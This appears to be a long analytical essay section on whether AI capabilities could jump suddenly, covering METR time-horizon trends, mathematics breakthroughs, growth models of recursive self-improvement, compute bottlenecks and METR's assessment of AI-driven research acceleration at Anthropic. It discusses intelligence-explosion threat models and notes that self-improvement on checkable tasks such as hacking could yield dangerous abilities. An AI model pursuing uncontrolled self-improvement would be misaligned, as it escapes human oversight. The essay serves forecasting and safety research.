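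Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported that in early 2025 the best systems could do tasks that take a person around 50 minutes, and that this task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reported that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the task length was doubling every 3.6 months.

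These numbers make a large jump in the past year unlikely. In December 2025 METR added Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Going from five hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings, or about 11 months at the recent pace, which is almost exactly the time between the two measurements. Yet the progress still surprised people who knew the data well. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how a METR employee forecast software abilities for all of 2026 in mid-January and found the forecasts "much too conservative" a month later.

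AI Impacts' standard also looks very demanding for a trend this fast. At the original rate, a ten-year jump would be about 17 doublings, enough to take a system from 50 minutes of work to more than 50 years of it. At the recent rate, a one-year jump would multiply the horizon by ten. A release that raised the horizon from one week to ten weeks would be a small jump by the standards of bridges and ships, but the new system could be much more dangerous than its predecessor.

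The exact horizons are less reliable than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent.

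Equal multiples of the time horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system moving through the 2-to-30-minute range would seem to leap ahead after a modest improvement.

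The most capable models have also been hard to measure. In February 2026 METR published a measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 but could not put a firm upper limit on its ability, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November METR added much longer tasks in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure".

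The new tasks include some that need judgement, and AI did far worse on those. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. If judgement is the last obstacle to human-level research, we can infer little from the smooth trend in software about how suddenly AI will overcome it. AI could also be close to producing its first useful design, since an all-or-nothing test would show zero until then.

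### ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematics results

The strongest recent evidence for sudden jumps comes from a reasoning test and from mathematics. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its unfamiliar, game-like environments, while the best AI models scored below 1 per cent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

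That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79. The adapted setup therefore added almost 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score with no change to the model. But the setup does not explain the enormous rise from under 1 per cent to more than 70 in eight months.

Steady progress in ability could produce a sudden jump in test scores. In the statistical model behind Epoch's mathematics index, a system's chance of solving a question depends on the gap between its ability and the question's difficulty. With the model's standard settings, a system five units below the difficulty succeeds 0.7 per cent of the time, and one five units above it succeeds 99.3 per cent of the time. If ability rose by one unit a month, the score on a set of equally difficult questions would go from 0.7 to 99.3 per cent in ten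 months, and from 12 to 88 per cent in the middle four. Scores will tend to rise this quickly on a test whose questions are similar in difficulty, and more gradually on one that mixes easy and hard questions.

Mathematics seems to have changed even more abruptly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. Fewer had been solved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. By AI Impacts' method of counting, those six months brought more than three decades of progress at the earlier rate.

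However, this progress consisted of many separate results, and the systems behind them improved in stages a few months apart. By the end of 2025, a few months after the Olympiad gold medal, AI was solving problems from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* benchmark that were designed for top experts. Soon afterwards, it solved a few of Paul Erdős's many unsolved problems. An OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture in May 2026, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

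A threshold helps explain why the number of solved problems rose so steeply. Mathematicians had accumulated open problems for decades, and AI could attempt all of them once it was good enough and cheap enough. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that in August OpenAI published solutions to ten major problems, which an unreleased version of Astra had found at a cost of roughly $2,000. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1 to 5 per cent of the problems OpenAI tried. If a company attempts 500 problems, raising the success rate from 0.2 per cent to 2 per cent takes it from one solution to ten, even though the model still fails on 98 per cent of them.

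Volume alone does not explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on which generations of mathematicians had worked. AI was also not just picking problems that a lucky example could settle. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human ones over the past decade. It is also unclear how far Astra was ahead of its immediate predecessors, so a fairly large single step in mathematical ability remains possible.

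If general ability had leapt, though, discovery should have sped up in many fields at once. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software flaws and a milder one in mathematics, but no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. AI companies may be keeping such improvements to themselves, and people may have found more software flaws because they spent more money looking for them. The public record in mathematics was also ambiguous at that point. METR counted only three AI solutions to problems on several well-known lists and called this weak evidence. Another list, of Erdős problems, was already changing quickly before AI had much effect. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), its keepers marked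 111 problems as solved between January 2024 and August 2025, though some of the solutions were years old.

This evidence fits steady but very fast gains that pass a series of thresholds better than it fits one leap in general ability. If progress works this way, the first system to match people at AI research would probably score only a little higher than its predecessor on a broad index. But it might be the first that could finish a whole research project without help, and so have a far greater effect.

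### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to find one short-term forecast on which they disagreed. In late 2021, they considered whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records Christiano's final probability as 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's as at least 16 per cent. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

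In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won. Christiano had written in advance that this outcome would raise his estimate of the chance of a "hard takeoff" from 30 to 50 per cent. He would take it as a sign that progress depended more on engineering effort and how much people chose to invest than on the smooth effects of larger models.

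Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes the result as incremental, and mainly a gain in reliability. The five problems the models solved were easy to medium by Olympiad standards, and neither company's model solved the sixth. A Google model had already solved a harder problem than those five in a similar American contest that spring. In 2024, a specialised Google system had solved four of the six Olympiad problems, including one harder than any the 2025 models solved. Gold medals are awarded for reaching a threshold score, so solving one more problem can turn a silver-level system into the first to reach gold.

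The forecasts also differed too little for the outcome to settle much. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would now find Yudkowsky's view twice as credible as Christiano's, because Yudkowsky gave the gold twice the probability. Without a gold, Christiano's view would have become only about 1.1 times as credible as Yudkowsky's. Even the doubling is probably too much, as Christiano acknowledged, because neither had thought about the question for long.

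Someone could also expect a gold medal without accepting Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence. One commenter took his side of the bet, probably for different reasons, and believed that most deep-learning researchers would have put the probability above 16 per cent. Christiano noted before the result that it could provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because companies had invested little in proving theorems and there was almost no trend to extend. Yudkowsky had proposed several other tests, including whether the world economy would double over some four-year period before the world ended, but the two could not find another clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

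## Would self-improvement compound or run down?

Self-improvement compounds if AI adds to research effort faster than further improvements get harder to find, and runs down if it does not. Economists have equations that weigh growing effort against growing difficulty, and several researchers have adapted them to AI.

### The growth equation

Let *A* stand for an AI system's ability at AI research. The usual model is:

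rate of growth of *A* = *k* × *A*<sup>*r*</sup>

The left side is how much *A* is rising per year at a given moment. The constant *k* sets the starting pace, and the exponent *r* determines how the pace changes as *A* rises. Suppose *A* has risen from 1 to 4. If *r* is 1, *A* rises four times as fast as it did at the start, so its percentage growth is unchanged, as with compound interest. If *r* is 0.5, *A* rises only twice as fast, because 4<sup>0.5</sup> is 2, so its percentage growth has halved. If *r* is 1.5, *A* rises eight times as fast, and its percentage growth has doubled.

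In the table below, *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.693, so *A* initially grows at a rate of one doubling a year.

| Years | *A* if *r* = 0.5 | *A* if *r* = 1 | *A* if *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 56 |
| 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | About 1,100 |

After one year the three results are so close that we could hardly distinguish them with a rough measure of ability. But if *r* is 1.5, *A* approaches infinity at about 2.9 years, a point called a vertical asymptote or singularity. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. Some limit that the equation leaves out would have to take effect first, though ability might rise enormously before then.

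### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of how research improves technology:

rate of growth of *A* = *δ* × *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

Here *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The number *λ* accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 50 per cent. The number *β* reflects how much harder ideas get to find. The higher it is, the more research each further percentage gain takes. If *L* stays constant, percentage growth slows as *A* rises.

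Now suppose that AI does all the research and that *A* measures how efficiently it uses chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The number of researchers is therefore *C* × *A*, where *C* is the available computing power. Replacing *L* with *C* × *A* brings in an extra *A*<sup>*λ*</sup>. Multiplying powers of the same number means adding their exponents, so the total exponent on *A* is:

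*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

This is above 1 when *λ* is greater than *β*, which means growth accelerates if the extra AI researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. Ord points out that the model describes AI getting cheaper to run, not more intelligent, so it may understate what would happen.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also use *r*, but for the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total amount of research doubles. They call this the returns to software research. In Jones's model it is *λ* divided by *β*. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.3, for example, Ord's exponent is 1.3 but the returns are 2. Both numbers pass 1 when *λ* equals *β*.

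To illustrate the threshold, Eth and Davidson imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so two AI researchers can run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is running down. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many would fit into eight months.

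Progress can be fast even as it slows. Suppose the first doubling in software after AI takes over all research takes a month. With returns of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. With returns of 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

### The time each generation takes

These equations assume that every gain immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before the system can contribute. In the August 2026 paper, Ord shows that if the time needed to produce each generation never falls below some minimum, ability cannot reach infinity by any particular date, however much each generation gains. Only a limited number of generations can finish before that date, and each one adds a finite amount.

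Growth can still be very fast. Suppose that each generation takes six months and adds the square of the current ability to itself. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 within two and a half years. This is faster than exponential growth, but ability remains finite at every point in time. The continuous version of this rule would reach infinity after six months.

Self-improvement produces an asymptote only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and keep halving, their total approaches 24 months but never exceeds it. Infinitely many generations would then fit into two years, so ability would pass every finite level even if each generation added the same small amount. If the *n*th generation instead takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the times still shrink towards zero, but their total grows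 without limit. The first ten generations take about three years and the first thousand about seven and a half.

Development time could not keep halving for long. By the twentieth generation, the company would have to design, train and test a new system in about a minute. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but Ord expects these rewrites to stop producing improvements quickly unless the model itself changes. Better methods for pretraining, the long first stage of training, take months to develop, and a new technology for making chips takes decades.

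Eth and Davidson think that the need to retrain would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because companies could use some of each gain to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could make its training runs a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for building a more powerful system. But progress can keep accelerating only if each run is shorter than the last, and they accept that this might not be possible.

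Even if the time per generation had a firm minimum, ability could grow too fast for any human response. If each generation took a minimum of six weeks and doubled ability, ability would grow more than 250-fold every year. Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI was shortening the generation time, settle into a steady exponential at machine speed, and then level off. It might level off well below the highest possible intelligence, for instance because the training data lacked information that some skills require.

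It would be hard to tell from the data which kind of growth was under way. If ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach an asymptote. Measurements over a short period cannot establish whether an asymptote exists, because that depends on the whole future course of growth. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

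The choice of scale can also mislead. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite without AI surpassing people in general, because an infinite horizon would only mean that AI did certain kinds of computer task with perfect reliability.

### Estimates of the returns

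Researchers can estimate the returns to research before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. In Epoch AI's data on image recognition, the best available, training efficiency appears to have doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4.

Eth and Davidson also looked at computer algorithms in general. A typical algorithm for large datasets became about 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers grew by about 7 per cent, which implies returns of about 4, a figure they consider especially rough. Their overall best guess for returns was 1 to 4, but they lowered it to 0.5 to 2 assuming a fixed stock of chips, because all the past improvements happened while computing power was growing.

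In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden start from the image-recognition figure and adjust it step by step.

| Step | Returns after this step |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
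| Researchers no longer get larger hardware with easy improvements to find | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements become scarcer by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments nearly cancel out, but most of them are larger than the gap between the final figure and the threshold of 1. They are also uncertain. For example, doubling the figure to account for capability is a judgement based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range for the final figure, from 0.4 to 3.6.

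*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several other estimates that are also close to the threshold of 1. Erdil and colleagues found returns of 0.83 for computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). Naam is much more pessimistic than any of these, estimating that the loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

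### How large an explosion might be

Returns slightly above 1 would accelerate progress only for a while, because there must be some limit to what software can do with a given set of chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that returns fall steadily as software improves and reach zero at the limit. If returns started at 1.2, they would drop below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress would then begin to slow.

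Estimates of how far software is from its limit are largely guesswork. A lifetime of human learning takes perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research would take about 10<sup>28</sup>. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement. The best possible software might be far more efficient still, because people learn from limited and badly organised material, with brains constrained by biology. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten in total.

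They define full automation as the point at which a company could replace each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They use surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model to estimate that software progress would at first become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They then run many simulations with different combinations of inputs.

In about 60 per cent of the simulations, AI made more than three years of progress in less than one year. In about 20 per cent, it made more than ten years of progress in that time. These are years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. About half of that progress came from more computing power, so it would take six years of the usual progress in software alone to equal three years of overall progress. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT.

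Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact numbers. Their model is conservative in holding the number of chips fixed, since companies would probably keep adding more. But it also leaves all the easy improvements to the fully automated researchers, when less capable AI would already have found many of them. A version in which AI takes over the research gradually gave similar results.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

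AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, many of the researchers might have little to do except wait for results. This compute bottleneck is probably the most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson expresses the objection using a standard formula from economics:

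pace of progress = (½ *K*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½ *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

*K* is computing power, *L* is research labour, and *ρ* measures how easily one can replace the other. If *ρ* is negative, extra labour alone can speed up progress only to a certain limit. The table shows how many times faster progress would be if labour grew while computing power stayed the same.

| *ρ* | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
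|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

In the wider economy, most estimates of *ρ* for workers and machines lie between −1.2 and −0.15. A study of American manufacturing implies a value of about −0.4. At that value, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now. Researchers at Epoch AI argued on this basis that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

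Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. The economic studies usually cover cases where labour per machine varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whatever they have most of, and estimates of *ρ* move towards zero. AI researchers might adapt in the same way within weeks by designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and learning more from small tests.

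More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments of a given size. A sceptic could reply that only experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs are informative enough, and that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of those. Davidson answers that the world can run fewer such experiments now than ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it did not.

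Data from AI companies have not settled how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. According to Tadepalli, estimates by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu range from no substitution at all to easy substitution, depending on what counts as the scarce input. As computing power became cheaper, companies bought much more of it per researcher, which suggests that the two can replace each other. But experiments on the scale of the largest models became more expensive, and companies did not respond by relying more on researchers, which suggests the opposite. The data cover only four companies and include many guesses about wages and research spending.

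Davidson thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress by a factor of 10 to 32, so the bottleneck matters only moderately at first. A millionfold increase speeds it up by a factor of 24 to 1,000. Davidson tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute for training could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

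### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Progress may also depend on chips because some innovations save more computing power in larger training runs, according to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. In small experiments, modern transformers needed about a sixth as much computing power as an older design, the LSTM, to reach the same performance. When researchers used 30 times as much computing power, the advantage grew to 26-fold. If the trend continued to training runs of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the total gain would be more than 20,000-fold.

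On these figures, most of the gain came from only two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Much of that gain came from using a few discoveries at a larger scale, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not increase scale in this way, so past data would overstate the returns they could expect.

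The evidence for this is thin. The experiments used no more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates to about 100,000 times as much computation. The essay also attributes much of the progress to better training data, which automated researchers might be able to produce without more chips. Its author thinks software has been improving about tenfold a year, much faster than the threefold rate behind some estimates of the returns. Using the faster rate would raise the estimated likelihood of an explosion.

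On balance, the author came to think an explosion less likely, and gives about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. That estimate is within Davidson's range, though the two disagree about how strong the bottleneck is.

### Efficiency and the share of tasks automated

Models based on Jones's equation treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the single measure of ability with two, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research work AI does with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

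An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and the share of research tasks it can do to improve quickly, and the slower of the two limits the pace. Suppose AI became infinitely efficient but could do only half of the research tasks. People would still have to do the other half, which would limit overall progress. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another, total research effort could be at most about six times what people could supply alone. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

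Suppose that AI could do nearly every task but the company had only enough chips to run one AI researcher for each human one. Total effort could at most double, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks. Without gains in efficiency, the number of AI researchers would stay fixed while ideas became harder to find.

Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency by comparing two growth rates. The efficiency of running AI has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort has therefore brought an estimated 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52.

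Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli counts a little under half of the horizon's growth, because the rest came from training with more computing power. This gives returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

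When Tadepalli simulated the model with many plausible combinations of inputs, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. In 37 per cent only capability improved fast enough, in 7 per cent only efficiency did, and in 7 per cent neither did. The 49 per cent depends on how Tadepalli chose ranges to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because efficiency was the slower of the two in 80 per cent of cases. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for knowing all the other inputs together.

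The capability estimate also makes the strong assumption that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. AI's poor results on METR's newer tasks suggest that it might remain unable to do some work requiring judgement, even work that doesn't take people long. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so an explosion could fail to happen even if both conditions for one were met. But the model could also underestimate acceleration, because it cannot fully represent AI with far better research judgement than any person, which the AI Futures Project expects to speed up progress substantially.

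Tom Cunningham, Whitfill and colleagues also separate capability from efficiency in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They focus on measuring how strongly each part of the loop responds to the others, without building up from individual tasks. Tadepalli notes that this approach requires fewer assumptions but makes less use of historical data.

### Would gains in coding carry over?

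In the growth equations, AI improves at whatever its developers need, but companies find it easiest to train AI on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automated research inside a data centre would produce systems that score ever higher on such tasks without becoming generally superintelligent. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

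Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programming is unusual because the internet contains an enormous amount of actual code, while for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Training a model on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. AI companies try to fill the gaps by building practice environments, but each one may take an engineer a week and correct only one weakness.

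Ord raises a similar doubt on mathematical grounds. Even unlimited effective compute might not make AI good at work with no clear method of grading, so the measure in a growth equation could go to infinity while AI remained worse than people at some things.

One reply is that better AI would learn from far less data, as people do. Reed answers that this does not help when the relevant data do not exist. AI could also practise in simulations, but it would need a way to tell whether success there meant success in the real world. Even in programming, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. In business or politics, success also depends on the preferences of millions of other people, which they reveal only when they act.

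A better reply is that automated researchers would not have to master every job in advance. They could invent a way for AI to learn on the job, then release a system that picked up new skills very quickly. Reed doubts that they could tell a good method from a bad one without trying it on a varied set of real problems. Patel's proposed tests, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, would partly meet this concern because they measure learning itself. But a method that works on video games may not work in a hospital or a foreign ministry.

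The loop could also weaken within AI research. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a review of work on self-improving AI, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress that a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. This can happen if its method for updating itself never changes. If the feedback is unreliable, errors can build up from one round to the next, and a change that helps one part of the system may damage another.

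Reed concludes that AI will become superintelligent in most fields only by working in the wider economy, where it can collect the missing data. This conclusion is more convincing for diplomacy or management than for hacking, because an AI can attack a copy of a program inside a data centre and see at once whether the attack worked. Self-improvement limited to checkable tasks could therefore still produce dangerous abilities.

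## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

The results of the growth equations depend mainly on how much each gain in AI speeds up the search for the next one. For years researchers could only infer this from chess programs, image recognition and small experiments. In 2026 they got direct evidence from inside a leading company, although it has kept most of the best evidence secret.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

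The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to study its research, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the scores covered unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try itself.

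Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give values from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

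When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but it was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. AI was mostly helping people do research rather than replacing them. METR found that it could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

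Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the case is stronger with the redacted evidence than with the public evidence alone. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were very unsure about it.

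METR had some reasons to be lenient with Anthropic. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies in future, and one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. However, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So the estimate does not appear to result from confirmation bias.

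### What it takes to double the pace

Cotra works backwards from the overall pace of AI progress to explain why doubling it is much harder than doubling each researcher's productivity.

AI progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. If each accounts for half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. If methods account for two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

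Finding better methods also takes chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each. To make discovery 2 to 3 times faster, AI therefore has to multiply labour by 4 to 9. That multiplier must be higher by now, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's tentative estimate for late 2026 is about 10.

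Under the same assumptions, doubling labour would speed up discovery by 41 per cent. If methods account for half of overall progress, that progress would speed up by only about a fifth.

A tenfold uplift also increases output more than making a team ten times larger would, because ten people rarely do ten times as much valuable work as one. Cotra compares it to a bubble where researchers experience ten days for every day outside.

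These figures depend on the equal split between labour and chips. If labour had a weight of 0.7, the first uplift would be 2.7 to 4.8 instead of 4 to 9. Someone who doesn't believe that AI makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast therefore has reason to think that the acceleration is smaller than METR estimated, or that AI caused less of it.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic employees answered informal polls in October with emoji on Slack. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the estimate of 10, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

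Code output is a more objective measure. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how producing eight times as much code might affect research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI does not help with the other half, then in the simplest economic model output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

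The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved most of their time to other tasks, so total code rises eightfold only if AI makes them about 23 times as fast at coding. If it is a good substitute, they will spend more than four-fifths of their time coding, and a fivefold speed-up is enough. Research output rises 2.75-fold in the first case and 2.9-fold in the second.

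Counting lines is a bigger problem, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, as it seems to have done in an earlier METR experiment. Adjusting by that experiment's central estimate would cut the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the gain in research output to roughly twofold. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered with before, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 times from coding tools, although some colleagues at METR disagree.

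This is far below 10. The difference is partly due to timing, since the code figures are from the spring and the polls are from October. Kwa's estimate also leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysing results, but that help would have to be very large to close the gap.

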